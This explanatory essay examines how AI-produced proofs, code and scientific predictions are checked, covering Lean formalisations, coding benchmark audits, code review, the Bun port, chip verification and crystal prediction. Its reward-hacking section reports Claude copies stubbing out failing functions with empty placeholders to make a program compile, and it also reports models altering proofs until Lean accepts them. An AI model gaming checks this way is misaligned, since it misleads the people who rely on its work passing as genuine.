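The same thing happened in the Navier–Stokes work. Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper concerns an operation, N⁻¹, that undoes a kind of differentiation. According to the paper, bounds on the derivatives of a function F up to order m + 4 are enough to control the derivatives of N⁻¹F up to order m. The closest theorem in the Lean code is weaker, because it requires bounds on the derivatives of F up to order m + 5 to reach the same conclusion.

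The difference comes from the method. Both proofs split F into waves of different frequencies and add up their contributions. Undoing the differentiation makes these contributions shrink more slowly, by one power of the frequency. In the paper, the four extra derivatives make up for this loss and leave contributions that shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency, fast enough for the sum over a two-dimensional grid to be finite. The Lean proof uses one derivative to make up for the same loss and then applies a more general theorem that requires four more, so it needs five.

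One extra derivative probably doesn't harm the main theorem, since F has derivatives of every order and Lean accepted the complete proof. But the Lean code that Bastounis and colleagues compared with the paper doesn't prove the printed four-derivative bound. They found a bigger difference at inequality (10.19), which is part of an argument that two solutions of the equations must be the same. The paper bounds a pressure term by a single quantity that measures the difference between the two flows. The Lean bound also involves how steeply that difference varies in space, and its proof uses other techniques.

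These mismatches arise when the only test is whether Lean accepts the code. The model writes a formal proof, runs Lean, and revises the proof until it passes, but no step compares the result with the paper. If the paper's proof contains an error, a faithful translation will never pass, so the procedure pushes the model towards a different proof.

Bastounis and colleagues make claims only about the translation, and their examples leave open whether the bounds printed in OpenAI's paper are correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has checked one of them, and referees still need to check the other.

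Whether that matters depends on what people want from the proof. Someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the paper, but a mathematician who wants to reuse Lemma 8.6 needs it to be right as printed. Bastounis and colleagues describe comparing the paper with the code by hand as delicate and highly time-consuming, and they present only two mismatches in detail from a paper of more than 120 pages. GPT-6 Astra described each mismatch in a little over three minutes, but only after the researchers had directed it to the right passage and told it that they suspected a mistranslation. These results don't show how many mismatches it would find, or wrongly report, in the rest of the paper.

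Meta's attempt to formalise whole texts went much worse. In spring 2026 the company announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations (definitions and theorems). Lean users who inspected the code soon disputed this. Jack McCarthy examined a book for which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements had a formal version, and he could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in the algebraic geometry book the system had proved only what Lean's public library, Mathlib, already contained. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful mainly by using other AI models. The Lean users caught the failures because they knew the mathematics and could read the code, but the amount of code is growing much faster than the number of people who can do this, and Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's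 Last Theorem alone runs to 13 million lines.

### The theorem on faithful translation

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their argument uses a definition that may define nothing.

A textbook author might pick a polynomial p from a numbered list of all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in a fixed set of variables. The author defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial if r exists. But if the equation has a solution for every n, there is no such smallest number, so r doesn't exist and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark.

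For polynomials with at least nine of the variables x₁ to x_k, no program can always determine whether n exists, even with access to an infallible solver for the halting problem. Bastounis and colleagues construct harder versions of the question by making the definition more complicated, and there is no upper limit on how hard these versions can be.

Lean can accept a bad translation. For example, the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n is always zero when x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so the author's n doesn't exist. But Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function makes n equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean accepts the remark.

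Bastounis and colleagues informally summarise their theorem by calling faithful translation harder than any computational problem, but the theorem matters less for ordinary papers than this suggests. It concerns a translator that must handle every possible text and always return either a faithful translation or a correct refusal. As with Rice's theorem, the result doesn't apply to a program that may answer "don't know", though they accept that a trustworthy translator would have to give that answer often. The theorem also matters less for ordinary papers because mathematicians usually prove that a number exists before they use it. Nor does it explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches, which a careful reader could find and which arose because nobody had made faithfulness a condition of success.

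The theorem does rule out a program that completely takes over the reading of definitions and statements. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't solve this, because somebody would then have to check the translation too.

### Proofs that only people can check

Most AI proofs are still written in prose. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians ran a challenge called First Proof to find out how good such proofs were. They posted ten problems from their own research and withheld the solutions. Team member Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford told Scientific American that they had looked for problems that required some originality and could not be solved by combining standard techniques.

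Publicly available models wrote a confident proof for each of the ten problems, and two were correct. At that rate, an expert would have to read five proofs on average to find a correct one. If each careful reading takes 20 hours (an invented but modest figure), finding each correct proof takes 100 hours of expert time. If the problems had been stated formally and the models had been required to supply Lean proofs, the eight bad attempts would have failed without anybody reading them.

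OpenAI also ran an internal model on the problems and posted its ten attempts on 14 February. Experts on the relevant topics, people on online forums and the First Proof team reviewed them. Six days later, OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it believed at least five attempts had a high chance of being correct. It had initially thought its proof of problem 2 was likely correct too, but the organisers' commentary and further analysis by mathematicians persuaded it otherwise. Several other attempts were still under review.

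Checking these ten proofs was slow even with so many people reading them, and the favourable verdicts were only that a proof was probably correct. OpenAI's researchers had strong reasons to get problem 2 right before publishing, but they still accepted a wrong proof. After experts commented, they also asked the model to expand parts of some proofs to make the reasoning easier to verify, so some of the work of checking shifted to producing the proofs.

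A prose proof can be checked well when the result attracts enough good readers. In May 2026 OpenAI released a model's disproof of a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős. He had proposed that, among n points in the plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows barely faster than n. A program can count the pairs in any single arrangement, but that can't refute the conjecture, because it concerns what happens as n grows without limit. The disproof needed an argument covering infinitely many arrangements, and mathematicians had to read it.

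The problem was famous, and several experts already knew it well. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who praised the result, had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Noga Alon of Princeton called it a "spectacular solution" in The Washington Post (2026). By August, mathematicians had written at least five papers that followed from the work. Those papers are also a kind of check, since people who build on an argument tend to find its errors. A less famous theorem would attract far fewer readers, and its errors could go unnoticed for years.

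### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each. OpenAI told reporters that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, would treat such claims as unverified until outsiders can run the model. His doubt is about how the model produced the papers, which doesn't determine whether the proofs are correct.

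Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation soon after OpenAI released them. On 7 October, one day after publication, OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, leaving 719. It also revised fourteen others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. OpenAI had warned that results without a formalisation could contain errors.

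The withdrawn and revised papers make up about 2% of the release. This figure is best treated as a minimum error rate, since hardly anybody had read most of the manuscripts after one day. The real rate will emerge only as specialists work through the papers or as OpenAI adds the further Lean proofs it has promised.

If each family has one main result, about 156 of the 372 main results have a Lean proof and about 216 don't. The model spent perhaps 650 hours of computing on those 216, not counting problems it failed to solve. At the 20 hours per careful reading assumed above, refereeing one paper from each of these families would take 4,320 hours. That is more than two years of full-time work, and referees are already scarce. For these results, checking takes far more human effort than producing them.

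The formalised 42% are easier to check, but somebody still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript. Specialists also have to judge whether the results in all 372 families are new or interesting, which a Lean proof doesn't show.

### The Yang–Mills proof

Even reading the statement can be hard, as OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory has shown. Physicists use this theory to describe electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces, and its predictions agree extremely well with experiments. Another Millennium Prize Problem is to prove that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object and has a mass gap, which means roughly that it predicts no massless particles.

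OpenAI's models produced a prose proof of existence on 9 September 2026. The company decided not to release it until it was formalised, because the work was so long and complex. The formalisation was completed on 16 October, according to OpenAI's statement in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a blog post by the Columbia University mathematician Peter Woit. It took up to 37 days, compared with 17 hours for Navier–Stokes. The Lean code ran to about a million lines, and the prose manuscript to 1,147 pages.

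OpenAI announced the result on 26 October but gave the material to a committee of five physicists, who withheld it while they checked it. In their 3 November statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in Lean agreed with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the Lean code agreed with the informal argument. They left checking the million lines of logic to the computer.

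Douglas and colleagues later reported that the statement of OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests of their own, which the submission passed.

A commenter on Woit's post explains how a statement can be too weak in this way. Mathematicians try to construct a quantum field theory as the limit of simpler theories on a grid, but the limit they reach may not be the theory they wanted. For instance, it might be a theory of particles that never interact, written in a complicated form that hides this. A formal theorem stating only that some theory satisfies the axioms would still be true. The commenter knew of no standard list of checks that would settle whether a construction deserved the name Yang–Mills. So the committee had to write part of the specification itself, which needs much rarer expertise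 than running Lean.

The five physicists were satisfied by 10 November, and they then published the Lean code. They withheld the prose proof, which they did "not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The mass gap remains unproved, but Edward Witten, who helped write the official description of the problem, called the result a "very important milestone".

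Woit disputes that OpenAI solved even the existence part. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he cites the official description, which excludes a weak form of existence unless the solver also establishes further properties of the limit, such as the mass gap. He argues that OpenAI has proved only this weak form. The committee's stronger tests may meet his objection, depending on whether the properties they cover satisfy that condition. Arthur Jaffe, who wrote the official description with Witten, sits on the committee. This adds to its credibility, but he is also judging work he agreed to help present. Lean can't resolve the disagreement, because both sides can accept every line of the code and still differ about whether it answers the Clay Institute's question.

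The committee's decision to withhold the proof also limited who could check it. Douglas and colleagues defend a short, fixed delay, arguing that the weak first statement shows why experts should look before the public does. Woit replies that secrecy kept knowledgeable people from challenging the claims for a month. There is some evidence that outsiders would have been useful, since other groups began using AI agents to write explanations of the Lean code within hours of its release. Those explanations also need checking, for the reason Bastounis and colleagues give about translating back from Lean.

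On 25 November the committee dropped the policy and released the remaining material, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems it knew about. The manuscript also covers two other theories, a version of the theory of quarks and a candidate for unifying the forces. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit describes the committee's assessments of those two parts as "highly incomplete" and its work on pure Yang–Mills theory as mainly a check that the Lean code agrees with the prose claims. The committee plans to recruit more experts to continue the review.

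## How much of software can tests check?

When Lean accepts a proof, the theorem holds in every case it covers. Programmers rarely seek that guarantee for their code. They usually rely on a test suite, which runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones. Running the suite takes little effort, so an AI system can write code, run the tests, read the failures and try again without waiting for a person.

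Here is a short function with three tests:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

assert is_leap(2024) == True
assert is_leap(2023) == False
assert is_leap(2000) == True
```

The function returns True if the year is divisible by 4. Each of the last three lines runs it on one year and stops with an error if the result is wrong. All three tests pass, but the function is faulty, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. A test for 1900 would expose the mistake. A programmer who remembered the century rule would write that test, but would probably also have written the function correctly.

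Testers can try every input only for very small problems, since even a function that takes two 64-bit whole numbers has 2^128 possible inputs. They therefore choose inputs that often cause trouble, such as zero or an empty list, and add a test whenever a user reports a fault. They also use fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of random or malformed inputs. Fuzzing mostly finds crashes, because nobody has written down the right output for a random input.

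### The oracle problem

Each test needs a way to decide whether a result is correct, which software researchers call a test oracle. The literature review *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) describes the difficulty of finding a good one, known as the oracle problem. A printed calendar can serve as the oracle for a program that identifies leap years. For a program that plans the shortest route for a delivery van with 500 stops, nobody may know the right answer. A tester can still check that shuffling the list of addresses doesn't change the route's length, but a broken program that always returns zero kilometres would also pass.

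Another common solution is to record what the program does now and use that as the expected result. This catches later changes, but it relies on the current behaviour being right. For the function above, the recorded result would be that 1900 was a leap year, so the test would fail when somebody corrected the function.

Tests written by AI models often have the same weakness. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Konstantinou et al., 2026) found that the expected results in such tests tend to capture what the code does rather than what its author intended. A follow-up study found that tests generated from faulty code detected about 14% of faults, compared with 25% for tests that weren't.

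Test suites written by models also reject correct programs. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, asked language models to write test suites for short programming exercises and ran the suites on programs known to be right or wrong. The suites accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct programs, often because the models had invented requirements that the exercise never stated. Most of these models wrote their suites without reasoning first. Letting stronger models reason first helped one but not another.

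When Chen and colleagues replaced each wrong expected value with the output of a correct program, many more suites became usable, and those suites still caught 94% of the wrong programs. So the models had chosen inputs that expose bugs but had given the wrong expected outputs for them. This repair requires a correct program, though, and a programmer who already has one seldom needs to write another.

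### Audits of two coding benchmarks

The best-known automatic test of AI programming, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed. It then writes a change, and hidden tests check whether the change works. To build the benchmark, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems, more than 5,000 reviews in total, and kept the 500 that seemed sound.

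It wasn't enough. In February 2026 OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports, at least 59.4% of them had serious flaws in the tests or the description. Most of the flaws were of two kinds:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded details of the solution that didn't matter. For example, one set of tests needed a function called *get_annotation*, a name that the description never mentioned. A correct repair that used any other name failed.
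- In 18.8%, the tests demanded extra features. One original repair had fixed three faults, and the tests covered all three, but the description given to the model mentioned only one.

Faulty tests were most likely in these 138 problems, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if all the other problems were fine, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, were flawed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had confidently put the share between 5% and 10%, partly because project maintainers had accepted the original repairs. Their acceptance shows that those repairs were good, but not that the tests would accept other good repairs.

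OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original repairs or problem descriptions, which had evidently been in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the problems that the auditors thought almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a new setting that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from the software's release notes. A pass could therefore depend on memory as well as programming skill.

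OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, July 2026) estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

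The engineers and the agents differed most over tests that were too weak, which let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers gave this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Weak tests are harder to notice than overly strict ones, because they leave no failure for somebody to investigate. Nobody examined the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true share may be higher.

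### Comparing tests with maintainers

A repair that passes good tests may still be unacceptable to the people who maintain the software. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures how often this happens. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, hired four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 repairs written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and, for comparison, 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted. They were not told whether a person or a model had written each repair.

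The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human repairs, so part of any gap must come from changing standards or differences in taste. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests.

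Some rejected repairs were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, problems that hardly any test suite checks for. Others passed the tests but broke other parts of the code or didn't fix the reported fault.

METR let each model submit only once, whereas human contributors usually get comments and try again, so the models might have done much better with a second attempt. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use. The newest model dates from September 2025, and later models may write cleaner code. The result still shows that a benchmark score can't simply be read as the share of real problems a model solves.

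METR found little sign of the overly strict tests that OpenAI described. Maintainers reviewed failed repairs for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid repair. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI concentrated on problems that models kept failing, and because a model can write a bad repair for a problem whose tests are also bad.

### Reward hacking

Tests are less reliable when the person or model writing the code is trying to pass them rather than write a correct program. Reward hacking means scoring well on a check without doing what the check was meant to measure. A program might return stored answers for the tested inputs, or a model might weaken the tests themselves. Developers often train models by rewarding code that passes, and a hack that passes gets the same reward as a real solution. Reward hacking can also distort estimates of a model's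 time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate.

Hidden tests and a ban on editing them make reward hacking harder, but the code still needs to be reviewed. The programmer Jarred Sumner saw a mild case of reward hacking when he told copies of Claude, Anthropic's model, to get a large program to compile (translate into a form a computer can run). Some copies got rid of errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty placeholders, so the program no longer did what those functions were for. Sumner fixed this by changing the instructions for the copies that reviewed the work.

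### Porting Bun

Sumner's project shows how much a good test suite can do. His program Bun, which runs JavaScript and TypeScript, was 535,496 lines of code in a language called Zig. It suffered from crashes and memory leaks that the compiler for another language, Rust, would have prevented. Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how Claude translated the whole program into Rust in 11 days, with about 64 copies working at a time. The model use would have cost around $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

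Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run on both the old version and the new one. On one version of Linux, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million comparisons. The tests also solved the oracle problem, because the port was supposed to behave like the old program and they already recorded how that program behaved. The copies worked first from the compiler's list of about 16,000 errors, then from the failing tests. Two days after the first full run, the number of files with failing tests had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted.

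Even so, Sumner didn't rely on tests alone. For every copy of Claude that wrote code, two others checked the code for mistakes and a fourth applied their corrections. He watched the process for most of the 11 days and read a good deal of the code himself. The team has since run 11 rounds of AI security review and put the parts of Bun that read files through 100 billion fuzz tests, which led to about 15 proposed fixes.

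The port still introduced 19 known faults, all since repaired. In one that over a million comparisons missed, the translated code put a necessary step inside a check that Rust leaves out of the finished product, so the step ran for developers but not for users. The same comparisons also missed a placeholder number that cut the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

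Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun and sells Claude, so he has an interest in a good result. Willison found outside evidence that the port works. He searched the installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the names of 563 Rust files, which suggests that the new Bun is running on millions of devices.

Ports are unusually well suited to tests. Bun's team had built its test suite over years, and the old program defined what the new one should do. A team writing new software starts with neither. The $165,000 leaves out Sumner's time and the cost of creating the tests.

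### Code review after the tests pass

In most companies, a programmer who finishes a change submits a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the shared code. Automatic tests run on the change, and a colleague reads it before it is added. Because of AI tools, the number of pull requests has grown much faster than the number of people who can read them.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company that aimed, from June 2025, to double its output with AI. The company measured output by pull requests per engineer and did not limit the use of AI tools. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. In their more cautious estimate, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.46 times to the AI tools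 themselves. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

The total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, because the company also had more active developers. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many to deal with. The company coped mostly by letting AI do more of the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
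| An automatic AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. Nearly all the extra work went into approving changes without comment.

He and colleagues found no sign that quality fell. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes weren't followed by more repairs than expected. But these measures miss security holes, outages, and code that becomes hard to maintain. The old reviews may have found little, in which case the company lost nothing by dropping some of them, or any damage could take years to show. The company was also unusually keen on AI, so its experience may not be typical.

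Other evidence on how much people review AI-written code is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the typical rate for AI-written ones was 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the data by contributor removed that gap, so a few very prolific contributors may account for it.

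AI review has not solved the volume problem either, according to the survey and interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, but those who used it for reviewing still had trouble with the number of pull requests. The interviews suggest that developers turn to AI reviewers because they are already overloaded.

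### From code to finished software

Reviewing is one of several steps between writing code and giving it to users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Using all the kinds of AI tools they studied raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases (finished versions for users) by 30%.

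Comparing 180% with 30% slightly overstates the loss. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an MIT article about the study, that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for the most independent AI agents, because those agents can't release software directly. Without those agents, commits increased by 140%, still far more than 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human work, such as review. They estimate how easily the one can replace the other, a quantity economists call the elasticity of substitution, at 0.25, which is low. Suppose for simplicity that code (C) and human work (H) count equally, and both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

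(½ · C^(−3) + ½ · H^(−3))^(−1/3)

If the amount of code doubles while human work stays the same, output rises by 21%. Unlimited code would raise output by only 26%, because people would still do their part at the old speed.

This fits the data, but the study can't separate review from the other human work before a release, such as deciding what to build. Developers may also put more changes into each release, in which case counting releases understates the gain. Still, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but no increase in use of new apps during their first three months.

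### Proving that a program is correct

Formal verification is a stricter alternative to testing. A proof assistant or similar tool checks a proof that the program meets its specification on every possible input. A leap-year function that treated 1900 as a leap year could not pass, provided the specification included the rule about centuries.

The standard historical example is seL4, a kernel, the central part of an operating system that controls memory and access to hardware. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced that they had proved its C code correct with the proof assistant Isabelle. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and took roughly two person-years to design and write. The proof ran to around 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including about nine spent on tools that other projects could reuse. Testing had found 16 faults in the C code, and the proof exposed another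 144.

Checking therefore took about nine times as much effort as writing the program, even though it was small and written by experts with a proof in mind. The 2009 proof didn't cover the compiler, the hardware or a small amount of low-level code, so Klein's team had to assume that these worked properly. Few organisations apart from makers of aircraft, military and security systems could justify that much effort.

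AI has made the proofs much easier to write. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave existing models formal specifications and asked for a program and a proof that it met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language with a largely automatic prover, 44% in Verus, a tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean. Most of the problems were small, much smaller than a kernel. But the proof checker rejects failed proofs with almost no effort, so a developer can try again. If each attempt had an independent 27% chance, success would take fewer than four attempts on average.

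In early 2026 Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, had Claude rewrite a larger program, the widely used data compression library zlib, in Lean. The new version came with a proof that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original.

### The specification

A program that "compresses" and "decompresses" data by leaving it unchanged would also satisfy that zlib theorem. Even with a proof, somebody has to notice this and add requirements, for example that the output must follow the published zlib format so that other programs can read it.

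Specifications can be long as well. The one for the seL4 kernel was about 4,900 lines, more than half the length of the C code. It is easier to read than the code because it describes what the kernel does but not how. It can also stay the same when programmers rewrite the code for speed.

Models struggle to write specifications from ordinary descriptions. On *Verina* (Ye et al., 2025), a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, the best model tested wrote a sound and complete specification for only about half the tasks. Newer models probably do better, but somebody still has to check that the specification matches the description, as with a formalised theorem.

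Translating a clear rule into code is much easier. When Chen and colleagues stated a rule exactly, such as "contains a double letter", and asked for a program that applied it, the models scored about 0.99 out of 1. Most software starts with vaguer requests. A company might want its messaging app to let only an account's owner read the account's messages. Before anyone can prove that the app does this, the company has to decide whether a moderator may read a reported message and what happens to the messages when the owner dies.

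## What can simulators and laboratory experiments check?

A test suite runs the finished program. An engineer designing a chip or a new alloy can't test the finished product, because it doesn't exist yet and may cost millions of dollars to make. She can instead use a simulator, a program that calculates how the product would behave. A simulator can give a result in minutes, but the result is only as good as the simulator's model of the world.

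Suppose a simulator of falling objects includes gravity but leaves out air. It predicts that any object dropped from 20 metres will land in about two seconds, which is nearly right for a steel ball and badly wrong for a feather. Running it a thousand times would only repeat the same error. To find the mistake, somebody has to drop a real feather or already know that air matters.

Such gaps do more harm when a program searches for the design with the best score. A program that used this simulator to design the lightest possible cargo drop would leave out the parachute, because a parachute adds weight and, with no air in the simulation, doesn't slow the fall.

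### Chip design

Chips should be well suited to simulation. Engineers write a chip's logic in a language much like a programming language, and a simulator can run that code one clock cycle at a time. The rules of digital logic are exact, so modelling any single part leaves little room for error.

The checking has to happen early, though, because a factory takes months to make the first physical copies, called first silicon, and nobody can rewire a finished chip. A serious fault usually means paying for a corrected version, called a respin. Engineers therefore try to find every fault before manufacture, a process called functional verification.

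The *2026 Functional Verification Study*, by Siemens EDA and the Wilson Research Group, surveyed 604 people who work on chips. It found that verification took roughly half of project time and that most projects were behind schedule. The share has long been near half, with Siemens reporting averages of 49% in 2007 and 56% in 2012.

Verification that takes half of a project's schedule can take much more than half of its labor. According to Siemens' *Part 8*, an article on the 2022 survey, a typical project had about as many verification engineers as designers, and the designers spent 49% of their time on verification. If the verification engineers did nothing else, checking took about 1.49 of every 2 hours worked, or three-quarters. Processor projects sometimes had five verification engineers for each designer, which would put the share above 90%. Those headcounts are peaks, so the true shares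 are probably lower. But because designers spent nearly half their time checking, adding almost any verification engineers takes the total past half.

Despite all this checking, the first version of a chip is rarely good enough for production. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, Harry Foster, the company's chief scientist for verification, reports that only 5% of respondents working on custom chips had this "first-silicon success", down from 14.4% in 2024.

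That fall is hard to interpret. Foster writes that the study doesn't establish a cause. Many participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the most complicated chips, so the 5% may not apply to simpler ones. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that the company changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so older results aren't directly comparable, and that many people skipped certain questions that year. Siemens also sells verification software, so it gains when customers worry about faults. Even if the success rate were several times higher, though, most projects would need a respin.

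Size is one reason faults escape. If a simulator runs a whole chip at 1,000 clock cycles a second, and the real chip will run at 3 billion, simulating one second of the chip's operation would take about 35 days. Engineers can go faster with special hardware called emulators, but they still see only a tiny part of what customers will do with the chip.

Faults also arise between parts that work properly on their own. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a finished chip can fail under real operating conditions even when every block is correct, every formal property holds and the software starts up in emulation. For example, one block might switch off a memory to save power while another needs it to stay on, and each would pass its own tests. The simulator could reproduce this failure exactly, but only if somebody thought to run the two blocks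 together in that situation.

In 2022, verification engineers spent more time debugging than on any other activity, including running simulations, and Foster calls debugging unpredictable. When a simulation fails, someone has to trace the fault to the design, the test or the simulation setup, and a faster computer does little to speed that up.

AI tools may help with chip verification. According to Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of participants in the 2026 survey said they used AI in verification beyond pilot projects, mostly for debugging, writing tests and analysing which behaviour the tests had covered. Only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated. Verification still took about half of project time, but chips also became more complex, so the survey can't show how much time the tools saved.

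### Predicted crystals

Materials scientists use simulators to predict which combinations of elements will form a stable crystal. The usual method, density functional theory (DFT), uses quantum mechanics to estimate the energy of an arrangement of atoms. A compound counts as stable if no mixture of other compounds made from the same atoms has lower energy.

For example, suppose a new compound of three metals has an energy 20 units below that of the best known mixture, so the calculation classes it as stable. If another compound of those metals, missing from the database, allows a mixture with an energy 30 units below that of the best known mixture, the new compound will tend to break up. The prediction is then wrong even if every energy in the database is exact. The energies also have errors, and they are calculated for absolute zero, whereas laboratories make crystals in furnaces.

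The calculations take little enough computing time to run on a large scale. In 2023 Google DeepMind introduced GNoME, an AI system that predicts whether crystals are stable. It screened about 2.2 million new structures and rated around 380,000 as highly stable, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* (2026).

Laboratories have made far fewer of GNoME's structures. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) compared them with a database of known crystals and found seventeen that laboratories had recently made. This is a minimum, since some crystals never reach that database. Most of GNoME's predictions have probably never been tried, so the count is little evidence of how many would fail.

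Stability is also only part of what makes a material valuable. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found little evidence that GNoME's candidates were at once new, credible and useful. The simulator can check at most their credibility.

### The A-Lab dispute

In November 2023 the team behind A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that in 17 days its robots had tried to make 58 predicted compounds and succeeded with 41. Software identified each product from its X-ray diffraction pattern, the set of lines that appears when a crystal scatters X-rays, and the system used the results to adjust its recipes.

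*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes how other scientists soon challenged the count. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the 41 compounds was new. They thought that about two-thirds were more likely to be known, disordered versions of the predicted crystals, and that other scientists had already reported most of the rest.

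A DFT calculation might predict a crystal in which iron and nickel alternate like the black and white squares of a chessboard. In the furnace, the two metals may instead settle on those sites at random, which is called disorder. The X-ray patterns of the two crystals can be nearly the same, apart from a few weak lines that only the ordered one produces. Software that doesn't compare both possibilities can easily report that the robot made the predicted crystal when it made the disordered one.

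In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team re-analysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers examined the new analysis. The team confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and classed the other four as inconclusive. They also removed one compound because it was in the system's training data by mistake, so the final count was 36 of 57 targets. They explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

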